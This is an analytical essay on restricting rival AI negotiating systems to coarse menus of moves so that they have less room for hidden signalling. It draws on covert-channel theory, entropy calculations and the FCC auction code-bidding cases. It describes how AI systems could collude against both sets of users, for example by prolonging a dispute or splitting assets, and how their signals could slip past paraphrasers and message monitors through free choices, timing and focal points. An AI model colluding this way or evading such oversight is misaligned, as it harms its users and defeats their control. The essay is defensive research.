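# Restricting rival AI systems to coarse menus of moves to limit hidden signalling

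## How can AI systems on opposing sides signal through their moves?

Rival governments, companies or political factions can each have an AI system bargain, bid or allocate forces for them in a dispute. The two systems are supposed to oppose each other, but they might do better by working together at the expense of both sets of users, and they could coordinate through their moves as well as through messages. One countermeasure is a coarse menu, a short fixed list of permitted moves with rounded quantities and set times, which is meant to leave little room for a hidden message in each move.

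Suppose two states dispute a fishing ground, and each lets an AI system run its negotiations and direct its patrol boats. The systems could prolong the dispute, because each keeps its budget and authority only while the dispute lasts. They could agree on which state wins, in return for later favours from the winner's system. Or they could divide up the money and equipment that both states have put under their control. All of this might still look like a hard-fought contest to the two governments.

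*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, uses "AI collusion" to mean any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This is broader than a textbook cartel, in which firms cooperate despite an incentive to undercut each other, because it also includes agents whose interests align from the start and whose cooperation harms other people. Such cases are relevant here because AI systems acting for opposing users may not have opposing interests themselves.

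Price-fixing also differs in who is harmed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, that when pricing software colludes, the company that runs it usually gains at its customers' expense. When rival AI systems collude, both of the parties that deploy them are harmed, so both have some reason to accept a restriction.

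For the two systems to collude, they must want something that their users do not want them to have, and a pact must be able to give it to both. Each must also recognise the other as a willing partner. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) addresses this problem by studying strategic vagueness as a way to start colluding. Finally, the systems need a way to agree on terms, and each must expect the other to keep them.

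There is some evidence that AI agents are willing to collude when given a secret channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents that accepted such a channel used it against the other players. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards collusion once they had a secret channel, though agents often planned to collude in text and then acted otherwise. Both experiments supplied the channel, whereas a coarse menu is meant for cases where the systems have to create one through their moves.

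### Why cutting the link is not enough

AI systems that bargain with each other could signal through their offers even if any network link between them is cut and whatever text still passes is read or rewritten. If the systems ran on isolated computers and a clerk carried the offers across on paper, system A would still have to learn what system B offered in order to bargain, and B would have to receive A's reply. Any difference that B can notice between two offers A might make is a possible signal.

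AI systems on opposing sides can signal through an action-based channel, in which the choice, size or timing of a move carries information instead of a message. Reid and colleagues list bid amounts and timing among the carriers of covert collusion, along with word choice and choice of topic. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden signals, notes more generally that AI agents have an open-ended space of messages, timings and tool actions for such signals rather than a fixed medium, and that a capable model can reshape this space as it runs.

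A paraphraser can destroy a signal in the choice of words, but the agent still chooses what to say. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) bounds the hidden information that survives ideal paraphrasing by the entropy of that choice, which is the average number of bits needed to describe it, given how likely each option is. (One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) For example, a paraphraser can reword "we offer four million for the northern sector", but it cannot change the sum or the sector without changing the offer, so any signal carried by the offer itself survives.

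Detection methods that look at messages can miss signals sent through moves. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) describes a test that replaces the partner with an outsider and checks whether the real partner's actions depend more on the wording of the messages than the outsider's do. A private code should produce such a difference. By design, the test does not cover codes that work through meaning or collusion that needs no messages.

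If both sides still want to conduct the contest, a designer should not aim to stop all information from passing between them, because almost every useful move has to pass some. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), a computer security paper, counts information as having flowed from one user to another if the second can deduce something about the first's inputs from what the system shows. An offer meets that standard because it reveals something about the bidder's position.

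Restrictions are better aimed at free choices, which are differences between moves that hardly affect the mover's success. A system can signal through these with almost no harm to its own side, for example by offering 4,000,300 instead of 4,000,000, replying at seven minutes past the hour instead of two, or sending a patrol from the eastern harbour when the western one would do as well. By contrast, a system that gives up a million to send a signal hurts its own side's result, and its users may notice. Removing only free choices should do the users very little harm, but nobody can neatly separate free choices from ones that affect the result in advance, and a rule that removes many of the first will usually remove some of the second.

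### Lampson's bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the idea of a covert channel. Lampson asked how a customer can run another party's program on private data and be sure that it leaks nothing to its owner. Blocking the program's files and messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a bill and the program can hide data in the amount. The program can also leak data through what Lampson named covert channels, paths that nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

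A move in a contest is more like the bill than the machine's load, because a rival has to see an offer just as the owner has to see the bill. Lampson classed the bill among the "legitimate channels". His first remedy was to restrict the form of bills, which cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate the leak, the customer must write the bill, and the service may only accept or reject it. This second remedy doesn't suit a contest, because a side can't compete if its opponent chooses its moves. For covert channels, Lampson also offered a less demanding option to customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry reliably per move or per unit of time. A coarse menu applies this option to moves.

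### Three restrictions and a gate

The menu combines three restrictions: a list of discrete options, fixed times and rounded amounts. Without a menu, someone selling a used car can name any sum at any moment, such as 6,843.17 at nine seconds past 2.06 p.m., and can add that the winter tyres are negotiable. With a menu, the seller picks one of nine sums, from 5,000 to 9,000 in steps of 500, once an hour on the hour. The seller can no longer mention the tyres, or signal through odd digits or the timing of the offer. If the nine sums are equally likely, the choice among them carries a little over three bits of information.

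In the same example, suppose the seller would take anything above 6,600 and the buyer would pay up to 6,700. The menu goes from 6,500 straight to 7,000, so a deal that both people wanted does not happen. That loss is the competence cost, the performance a side gives up because the best move is missing from the menu or has to wait for the next set time.

A gate, which can be software or a person, enforces the menu by passing on only the moves listed there. In the fishing dispute, it would stand between each system and the outside world, hold each permitted move until the set time, and refuse anything else. Millen's paper notes that even error messages denying a user access are a source of information. If the gate told the other side about a refused move, a system could signal by attempting forbidden moves, so the gate should report a refusal only to the system that made the attempt.

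Under these restrictions, the systems can still signal through their choice among permitted moves. This residual capacity cannot reach zero as long as they have real choices to make.

### Acting together without a signal

Parties can also act in concert without exchanging messages, which is called tacit coordination. This often relies on a focal point, an option that each party picks because it expects the others to find it the obvious choice. *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022) recounts a well-known case from the stock market. Market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell shares, once quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 economists found that they were avoiding the odd eighths. Many people read this as tacit collusion, since it kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Later theorists explained it by focal points,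 with even eighths as the obvious choice. The coarse price grid may have made it easier for the dealers to coordinate.

AI systems may also be able to coordinate without signalling. *Multi-Agent Risks* notes that two decisions can become correlated only if some information links them, but that the link may be a common cause instead of communication. Two systems built on the same model share a very large common cause. Each might reason that the other, as a near-copy, will hold back if it does. No filter on what passes between them can stop this, because they don't need to exchange anything during the contest.

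Signals and focal points can also work together, which is the most serious challenge to the whole approach. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces the ordinary program in Lampson's setting with an agent that reasons about what its partner will understand. Unlike an ordinary program, which has no reason to leak one part of a customer's record over another, a strategic agent can pick the most damaging fact, such as an overall credit score. If both agents already regard that fact as the obvious one to send, they use no channel capacity to identify it and only need to send the answer. In the extreme case one bit is enough, so a tight limit on information need not tightly limit harm.

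Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that a capacity limit protects the customer under any one of three conditions: the sender is not strategic, the parties lack the common ground to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available. The threat model here assumes a strategic sender, which rules out the first condition, and the second is doubtful because the systems have similar training. The third condition remains, but a single choice between two equally likely moves already carries one bit.

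This argument concerns leaked data and is not an experimental result, so how far it applies to pacts is a matter of judgement. It seems to apply well to simple ones. Whether to prolong a contest is a yes-or-no question, and two systems that both find the question obvious need to exchange very little information to settle it. A pact to divide dozens of assets over several months, with payments that depend on events, looks harder to negotiate through a narrow channel, unless a focal point such as an equal split supplies most of the terms. Systems also can't use all of the menu's capacity for signalling without hurting their play, because a system that picks a move for its signal will often have to pick a worse one.

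A coarse menu of moves is worth imposing only if it reduces the AI systems' ability to signal more than it reduces their competence, and only if the signalling still possible is too limited for them to form a pact that would seriously hurt their users.

### Has anyone proposed or tried this?

Restricting rival AI systems to coarse menus of moves does not appear to have been proposed as a complete measure. It combines parts from auction design, where sellers have restricted what bidders can express, and from computer security, where engineers have spent decades measuring and narrowing covert channels like Lampson's. *Multi-Agent Risks* reported in 2025 that few works proposed any way to mitigate AI collusion, and those few mostly dealt with narrow economic settings.

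*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an early related design, the "low-bandwidth Oracle", a question-answering AI that may reply only from a list of allowable answers, in the extreme case yes or no. The restriction is meant to stop the AI from persuading people to release it, and the design includes no second system that might look for a signal in the answers.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) make the closest direct proposal in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*. They suggest that agents submit moves simultaneously without seeing each other's, as in a sealed-bid auction, and that platforms limit messages to what the task requires. They would also delay reports of rivals' actions and release only totals. They warn that agents may still coordinate through timing, the order of actions or faint correlations in their outputs, and that restrictions that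 hinder collusion also hinder useful work. Reid and colleagues also recommend structured handoffs instead of free text, but their stated aim is to leave agents fewer channels for open collusion. Neither work tests rival systems restricted to a menu of moves.

Experiments address the question only indirectly. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gave a general mathematical account of collusion between learning agents and found support, in theory and in trials, for three ways of changing a game to reduce it, though *Multi-Agent Risks* describes the games as toy ones. *CollabSim* (2026) narrowed the message bandwidth between cooperating AI agents and found that cooperation and coordination generally declined, partly because the agents did not reliably use the limited bandwidth for what mattered most. This is mildly encouraging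 for a designer who wants to disrupt collusion, but these agents were exchanging open messages on a shared task, and colluders with a plan might use the bandwidth better.

The closest thing to a test of coarse moves is the study by Cartea and colleagues, and its result is evidence against using them. They modelled learning algorithms that compete as market makers and varied the tick size, the smallest permitted step between prices. A coarse price grid leaves several stable outcomes, and the algorithms often settled on one that was more profitable for them. In one setting with a coarse grid, about 73% of starting points ended at the price a monopolist would charge. With finer grids, most of the learning methods lost nearly all of their excess profit, while Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, kept a good part of it.

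*Multi-Agent Risks* cites the study as evidence that a larger tick can obstruct collusion, but according to the study's abstract, a large tick obstructs competition. The algorithms in the main model could not see each other's prices, so the coarse grid had no signalling channel to remove. The study shows that a coarse grid can help rivals reach a collusive outcome without signalling, but it doesn't show how much signalling the same grid would remove between systems that could see each other's moves.

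## How many bits can a move carry, and how many does a coarse menu remove?

The information in a move depends on which other moves the system could have made and how likely each was. A system that can only make one offer tells its rival nothing by making it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, which gives a result in bits when the base is 2. An offer that names one of eight equally likely fishing zones carries three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the zone. Using the logarithm also means that information adds up, so two such offers, which have 64 possible combinations, carry six bits.

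In practice some options are likelier than others. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, starts from single events. Learning that something with probability $p$ has happened gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a surprising event gives more information than an expected one. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the options:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

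The entropy of a choice among $k$ options is at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and it reaches that maximum only when all the options are equally likely. If a system bids for a favourite zone half the time and spreads its other bids evenly over the remaining seven, the entropy of its choice is about 2.4 bits. If it always bids for the favourite, the entropy is zero.

Entropy describes how a particular sender uses its options, while capacity is the most information any sender could get through the channel. Shannon's simplest case was the teletype, which had 32 symbols of equal length. Each symbol can carry five bits, so a machine that sends $n$ symbols a second has a capacity of $5n$ bits per second, whether or not anyone uses all of it.

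Noise lowers capacity. Millen describes a toy computer with three users, in which any user's input flips a switch that all of them can see. One user can send another one bit per observation if the third stays quiet, but nothing if the third user's inputs are equally likely to add a flip or not. A gate that passes on permitted moves unchanged adds no noise, so a designer should assume that a menu of $k$ moves has a capacity of $\log_2 k$ bits per move.

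### Option, amount and time

An offer usually has several parts, and they can depend on each other. A system might pay more for a rich zone than for a poor one, so anyone who knows the zone already knows something about the payment. The chain rule, which Shannon gave for two parts and Scarlett's notes extend to any number, deals with this by counting in each part only what the earlier parts leave open:

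$$H(\text{option, amount, time}) = H(\text{option}) + H(\text{amount} \mid \text{option}) + H(\text{time} \mid \text{option, amount})$$

The vertical bar means "given".

Suppose an AI system can bid for any one of eight fishing zones, offer any whole-dollar amount from $4,000,000 to $4,999,999, and submit its bid at any second of an hour. The designer's menu keeps all eight zones but permits only nine payments, from $4.1 million to $4.9 million in steps of $100,000, and the gate releases every bid on the hour.

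| Part of the offer | Choices without a menu | Bits | Choices with the menu | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | 8 | 3.0 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Payment | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Time | 3,600 | 11.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole offer | 28.8 billion | 34.7 | 72 | 6.2 |

The menu lowers the maximum number of bits an offer can carry by about 82 per cent. Of the 28.6 bits it removes, 16.8 come from the payment and 11.8 from the timing.

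The residual capacity is a more informative measure than the percentage removed, which depends on how finely one counts the moves that the menu rules out. If the rival could read the arrival time to the millisecond, an unrestricted offer would carry up to 44.7 bits and the same menu would remove 86 per cent of them, but the residual capacity would still be 6.2 bits.

At 6.2 bits each, 100 offers can carry about 617 bits. Ordinary English contains about 1.34 bits of information per character, according to Scarlett's notes, so 617 bits would hold about 460 characters, or a short paragraph. The rival's offers could carry as much back. If a system may also skip a round, the designer has to count silence as a seventy-third move, though this adds only 0.02 bits per round.

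### Why these figures are upper bounds

A system could reach 6.2 bits per offer only by using all 72 offers equally often, including large payments for poor zones. If only three of the nine payments were sensible for any given zone, the payment would carry 1.6 bits instead of 3.2, and the whole offer would carry 4.6. The entropy of a series of offers is also lower than the sum of their separate entropies whenever earlier offers help to predict later ones, as they do when a bidder raises its price by one step each time. The ordinary content of an offer, such as which zone the bidder wants, also uses some of the bits, which leaves fewer for a hidden message.

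The bound is valuable because it holds for every possible code. Scarlett's notes prove that the mutual information between two variables, which measures how much one tells you about the other, never exceeds the entropy of either. A rival that sees one of 72 offers therefore can't learn more than 6.2 bits from it. The rival also can't recover what the gate has rounded away, because processing a signal never adds information about its source. So a designer doesn't have to guess or detect the code, as someone reading the systems' messages for signs of collusion would.

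Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, extend the limit from messages to joint behaviour. In their model, one controller sees private information and acts, and a second sees only those actions before it acts. The pair's behaviour can depend on the private information only up to the entropy of the first controller's actions, and they can achieve any pattern of behaviour within that limit. The limit doesn't apply to anything both controllers know from the start, so it doesn't prevent two copies of one model from reasoning their way to the same plan.

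Low entropy in a record of moves does not rule out hidden signalling either. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language-model agents instructed to communicate through numbers produced sequences with markedly lower entropy than random ones. The paper treats low entropy as a hint of structured signalling, because it means the agents keep reusing a few symbols. If the entropy in a gate's log is two bits per move, each move carries at most two bits, but the agents could be using all of that to collude. A hundred moves spread over 72 options are also too few to estimate entropy well, whereas the upper limit of $\log_2 72$ bits per move can be calculated from the size of the menu alone.

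### What a signal costs the sender

The calculation so far treats all moves as equally good, but a system can make only so many worse moves to send a signal before its payoff falls too low. Its usable capacity is the largest entropy its choice of moves can have while its average payoff stays above some level $V$.

Let $u_i$ be the payoff of move $i$ and $p_i$ the probability of choosing it. The sender maximises its entropy subject to $\sum_i p_i u_i \ge V$ and $\sum_i p_i = 1$. Natural logarithms make the algebra simpler, and dividing the result by 0.693 turns it back into bits. With a multiplier for each constraint, the quantity to maximise is

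$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \beta\Big(\sum_i p_i u_i - V\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero gives $-\ln p_i - 1 + \beta u_i + \lambda = 0$, so $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta u_i}$. The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the constant. Writing $T$ for $1/\beta$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

This is the softmax rule, and *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) notes that it is the only distribution that achieves this maximum. The sender should use every move, with a probability that falls exponentially with the payoff the move gives up. The temperature $T$ measures how much payoff the sender is willing to lose. When $T$ is near zero, the sender almost always makes its best move, and when $T$ is very high, it chooses almost uniformly at random.

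Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, describe a single decision with three moves that pay 4, 3 and 0. The softmax rule gives the following trade-off:

| Temperature | Chance of the moves paying 4, 3 and 0 | Average payoff | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88%, 12%, 0.03% | 3.88 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 72%, 27%, 1% | 3.68 | 0.93 |
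| 2 | 57%, 35%, 8% | 3.34 | 1.28 |
| Very high | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.33 | 1.58 |

A sender gives up little payoff for the first bits. Giving up 0.12 adds about half a bit, while the last step in the table gives up 1.01 and adds only 0.31. The softmax rule also does better than more obvious rules. A sender that tossed a fair coin between the two better moves would average 3.5 and send one bit, but the softmax rule sends 1.14 bits for the same average payoff by choosing the worthless move about 4 per cent of the time.

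Sokota and colleagues use this decision to illustrate how available capacity can go unused, which is somewhat reassuring for a designer. If the sender first learns always to take the 4, the receiver has no reason to pay attention to its moves, and the sender then has no reason to start signalling. Systems that can reason about each other may start signalling more easily than the simple learners in the example.

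The same diminishing returns hold in long contests. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, study an agent whose moves change the state of its environment, while a receiver sees only the states. They prove that capacity is a concave function of the reward the agent must keep, so each further equal sacrifice of reward adds no more capacity than the one before. In a simple ball-catching game with three possible moves, their trained agent sent 0.2 bits per move without error while its average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5. It gave up roughly a tenth of its reward to send about an eighth of the 1.58 bits that a choice among three moves could carry.

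One can also calculate capacity by counting the sequences of moves whose average cost stays within a budget. *Multivariate Analytic Combinatorics for Cost Constrained Channels and Subsequence Enumeration* (Lenz, Melczer and colleagues, 2021) proves directly that this gives the same capacity as maximising entropy.

### Which bits the menu removes first

Coarsening looks much better when we count what each bit costs the bidder. Suppose the other side accepts every bid, so each extra dollar offered is a dollar lost. Without a menu, a bidder can vary the last three digits of its payment at random at an average cost of about 500 dollars. Those digits carry 10 bits, so each bit costs about 50 dollars. The exact second of the bid carries another 11.8 bits and costs nothing, unless delay matters. With the menu, a bidder that sends one bit by tossing a coin between two neighbouring payments loses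 50,000 dollars on average, about a thousand times the 50 dollars per bit it would lose by varying the digits.

If the bidder is limited to an average loss of 500 dollars per offer, it can send about 22 bits per offer without a menu. With the menu, and with one zone and one payment clearly better than the rest, it can move up a step only about once in 200 offers, and the softmax rule gives it 0.045 bits per offer. Over 100 offers, that is 4.5 bits instead of about 2,200. The menu therefore removes far more than 82 per cent of the usable capacity for a bidder that can't afford to play badly. Coarsening removes last digits and exact seconds, which the bidder can choose almost freely, before it restricts the choices that matter to the result.

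There are two reasons not to rely on the lower figure. The first is that a menu can still contain choices that don't affect a system's payoff. If two zones are equally good, the choice between them carries a full bit without lowering the payoff, and 100 such choices carry 100 bits. Rounding payments doesn't remove these choices. A designer who knows the payoffs well enough could look for such near-ties and remove one of each pair, or have the gate pick between them at random, but in a complicated contest many ties will be hard to spot. Experiments are needed to measure how much systems manage to signal through the choices that remain.

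The second reason is that the loss may not fall on the system. A system that aims to prolong a dispute can overpay with its users' money, limited only by how much bad play they will tolerate before they step in. They may tolerate a lot, since an offer that is one step too high can look like an honest misjudgement. Cuff and Zhao ask how much two stock-trading systems trying to collude in moving market prices could signal through the timing of their trades without hurting their profits. If profits don't matter to the systems and nobody is checking, the amount they could signal rises back towards the full capacity. The ceiling of 6.2 bits per offer applies whatever the system's goals, but the figure of 0.045 applies only if something restrains the system.

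Even 4.5 bits over a whole contest is more than the one bit needed to answer a yes-or-no question, so the objection that one well-chosen bit can do serious harm still applies. Measuring entropy can't resolve this objection, because entropy doesn't depend on what a message is about. Shannon considered meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem.

### Shorter menus or fewer moves

A designer who wants to go below 617 bits can shorten the menu or allow fewer moves. If a system makes $n$ moves from a menu of $k$ options, the ceiling is $n \log_2 k$ bits. The ceiling is therefore proportional to the number of moves but grows only with the logarithm of the menu's length.

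| Options per move | 100 moves | 50 moves | 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 617 bits | 308 bits | 62 bits |
| 36 | 517 bits | 258 bits | 52 bits |
| 8 | 300 bits | 150 bits | 30 bits |
| 2 | 100 bits | 50 bits | 10 bits |

Removing half of the 72 options cuts one bit per move, or about 16 per cent, while halving the number of moves cuts the total bits by half. To match that by shrinking the menu alone, the designer would have to go from 72 options to about eight, which probably means giving up either the choice of zone or the choice of payment. Shannon similarly observed that doubling the time roughly squares the number of possible messages.

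Once a menu is fairly short, cutting the number of moves reduces capacity more than shortening the menu further. It also reduces competence, since a system that moves less often reacts more slowly. Capacity falls only if each move stays as simple as before. If the designer replaces ten separate bids with one package of ten bids, the package has $72^{10}$ possible forms and carries 62 bits, just as the ten bids did.

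Reducing the number of moves cuts the ceiling proportionally, and does the same to usable capacity if the sender can bear a fixed loss on each move. Usable capacity falls by less if the sender has a fixed amount to lose over the whole contest. The bidder that can afford to lose 500 dollars per offer over 100 offers can lose 50,000 dollars in all. If it makes only 50 offers but can still lose the same total, it can deviate on twice the share of its offers, and its usable capacity falls only from 4.5 bits to 4.0. A sender that is already rationing its signals loses little capacity when the designer removes moves it would mostly have played without signalling, so limiting the number of moves works best against a system that can signal freely on every move.

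Partners can signal to each other even with a menu of only two moves. Cuff and Zhao describe a guessing game that Olivier Gossner and two co-authors solved in 2003. Only Alice knows a random sequence of heads and tails in advance, and she and Bob score a point whenever both guess the next toss correctly. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the game starts they can communicate only through their guesses. They score half the time if Alice always guesses right and Bob guesses at random, but they can score more than 80 per cent of the time if Alice sometimes guesses wrong on purpose to tell Bob what is coming.

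## What happened when auction designers restricted bids?

In the 1990s, some companies bidding for radio frequency licences from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used the last digits of their bids to warn rivals off. The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a short list of amounts, and later it also hid who was bidding. The bidders were companies run by people, but their position was similar to that of AI systems behind a gate. FCC rules barred companies that wanted the same markets from discussing bidding strategies, so bids were the obvious place to signal.

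### Market numbers in the last three digits

The FCC began auctioning licences in 1994 and has sold most of them in simultaneous ascending auctions, which offer many licences at once. In each round, a company can bid on any licence it is eligible for, and a new bid must beat the standing high bid by a minimum increment, often 10 per cent. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. Each standing high bidder then wins and pays what it bid. This format helps companies assemble sets of licences that are worth more together than apart, but it also gives them many rounds in which to watch and respond to each other's moves.

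Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied the DEF auction, which was named after the three frequency blocks on sale and ran from August 1996 to January 1997. The FCC had divided the country into 493 numbered markets and offered three licences in each. The 153 registered bidders placed 23,157 bids over about 275 rounds. They bid in whole dollars, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name.

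In code bidding, a company ended a bid with the three-digit number of a market to send a rival a message. This cost less than $1,000, a small amount when many bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. In the best-known case, the telephone companies USWest and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. After they had traded bids there for several rounds, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, which McLeod had held at $287,000 since round 24. USWest used the last three digits to show McLeod that the Waterloo bid was a response to its bidding in Rochester.

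McLeod took Waterloo back in the next round for $345,000, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, but it also bid again for Rochester. USWest then bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa licence that McLeod held, and raised its own bid for Rochester to $1,059,000. McLeod recovered Marshalltown and gave up Rochester. Klemperer (2002) points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that the punishment bids cost USWest nothing, because McLeod outbid it on both Iowa licences.

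The FCC's designers had not foreseen that bidders would signal through the last three digits of their bids. Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, explain that an honest bidder spending hundreds of millions has no reason to care about those digits, so designers who weren't thinking about collusion had no reason to care either. Bidders could choose the digits almost freely, and they quickly noticed this. Marshall and Marx cite evidence of similar signalling in one of the FCC's earlier auctions.

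### Did the signals lower prices?

Cramton and Schwartz found that six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly. They won 476 licences, about 40 per cent of the spectrum weighted by population. On the D and E blocks they paid about $2.50 per person in the area covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies, competition was stiffer and the two groups paid nearly the same.

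The gap on the D and E blocks cannot all be attributed to signalling. Sprint, which did not signal, paid $6.16 per person, and without it the non-signallers' average falls to $3.58. Adjusting for differences between the markets, such as population growth and the number of early bidders, also narrows the gap, to $3.06 for signallers against $4.41 for non-signallers. AT&T won 223 of the six signalling companies' 476 licences, so anything else that helped it buy cheaply would look like a benefit of signalling.

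Prices were also hardly lower on the licences that companies won after a successful threat. Cramton and Schwartz estimated that these licences sold for a total of $12 million to $18 million less than they would have without signalling, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. The licences that companies bid on as punishment sold for about $5.5 million more in total than they otherwise would have, because the victims had to pay extra to get them back.

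Cramton and Schwartz think these direct estimates are too low. Companies make threats where a rival is pushing up the price, so the licences involved would have been unusually expensive anyway. A company known to retaliate may also face less competition on licences where it never has to make a threat. They compare this to a price war between oligopolists, in which prices are low during the war but the threat of another one can keep them high afterwards.

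I find this argument plausible, but the price data can't confirm it, and Cramton and Schwartz describe their evidence of signalling as circumstantial. The auction is much better evidence that bidders will find and use a nearly free signalling channel than of how much money they make from it.

### Nine permitted bids

The FCC's answer was click-box bidding, which it has used since its sixteenth auction. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe how it worked in two later sales. For each licence, the bidder picked one of nine amounts on a screen. The lowest was the standing high bid plus the minimum increment. The others were about 1.1 times that amount, 1.2 times and so on, rounded, and the highest was usually 80 to 90 per cent above the standing bid. In the 700 MHz auction of 2008, the FCC offered at most three amounts. The bidding software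 works as a gate, and a bidder can no longer write a market number into a bid. (It also can't add an extra zero by mistake, which several bidders had done when they typed their bids.)

Bajari and Yeo compared one auction from before the change with three from after it:

| Auction | Permitted amounts | Bidders' names | Bids placed | Above the minimum | More than 5% above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
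| C block, 1995–96 | Any | Published | 27,763 | 48.7% | 4.3% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | 9 | Published | 19,798 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| AWS-1, 2006 | 9 | Published | 16,197 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | At most 3 | Hidden | 36,418 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Most of the fall from 48.7 per cent to 1.1 per cent happened because the click-box menu removed nearly all small increments above the minimum bid. In the C block auction, about 44 per cent of all bids exceeded the minimum by 5 per cent or less. The menu offers almost nothing in that range, since its second option is about 10 per cent above its first. Many of these small increments were probably innocent. In the DEF auction, Cramton and Schwartz found 1,551 bids ending in 1, and they think most of these bidders were trying to beat a rival's bid in the same round by a dollar.

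The last column is a fairer comparison, because bidders could still bid well above the minimum after the change. The share who did so fell by about three-quarters between the C block auction and Auction 35. Bidders can use these jump bids to intimidate rivals or to show how much they value a licence, so the fall is some evidence that they were signalling less through the amounts they bid.

After the change, bidders used very little of the capacity the menu left them. In AWS-1, 98.5 per cent of bids were at the minimum. Even if the remaining bids were spread evenly over the other eight amounts, the bid amount would have an entropy of only about 0.16 bits, out of a possible 3.2.

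It is hard to say how much of this is due to the menu, as Bajari and Yeo acknowledge. The C block auction had 255 qualified bidders, many of them small, and no minimum opening bids. The later auctions had minimum opening bids, and the 700 MHz auction had much larger companies. The licences and the mobile phone industry also changed over those twelve years. Bidders may have found subtler ways to collude, or there may have been no collusion in any of the four auctions. The four also don't include the DEF auction, where Cramton and Schwartz documented the code bids. So nobody has measured the same signalling before and after the menu, although the menu certainly made the old kind of code bid impossible.

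### Retaliation without the digits

Bidders restricted to a menu of amounts could still choose which licence to bid on, and that choice alone can carry a threat. In the AWS-1 auction, bidders had nine permitted amounts per licence, and their names were published. T-Mobile had held the high bid on Hawaii since round 55, and a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, had held the high bid on Columbia, Missouri, since round 62. Cavalier then bid on Hawaii. In round 117 T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, for the only time in the auction. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

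This is the same tactic that USWest used against McLeod, but without a message coded in the digits of the bid. Bajari and Yeo describe T-Mobile's bid as retaliation. The bids can't prove T-Mobile's intentions, but it is hard to think of another good reason for a single bid on Columbia at that moment.

The capacities of the two channels are easy to compare:

| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
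| Last three digits of a typed bid | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Permitted amounts for one licence | 9 | 3.2 |
| Which AWS-1 licence to bid on | 1,122 | 10.1 |

The FCC closed a channel that carried about 10 bits per bid, but bidders could still signal through their choice of licence, which carries about 10.1 bits when they bid on one licence per round. USWest had already used both channels in a single bid. Companies can also bid on several licences at once, and a free choice of any two AWS-1 licences would carry about 19 bits.

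Signalling through the choice of licence is usually more expensive than signalling through the last three digits of a bid, because a company that bids on a licence it doesn't want may have to buy it. This risk is much smaller for a threat. USWest and T-Mobile each bid on licences that their rival had held for dozens of rounds and would probably take back, so the threat was likely to cost them little or nothing. For messages that are not threats, bidders could probably use much less of the 10.1 bits that the choice of licence can carry.

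But a threat needs far fewer than 10 bits. As in Schroeder de Witt's argument about leaked data, T-Mobile did not have to use any bits to name Hawaii, because Cavalier had just bid there and could work out the connection.

The DEF auction had already given some reason to doubt that removing the digits would stop threats. Cramton and Schwartz searched the bids by computer for cases in which a company had just lost a licence to a rival and then bid on another of the rival's licences, one in which it had shown no recent interest. They checked the results by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation. The company used market numbers in 23 of these, and in 12 of those it won the licence it wanted within five rounds. It used no market numbers in the other 14 and succeeded in 7.

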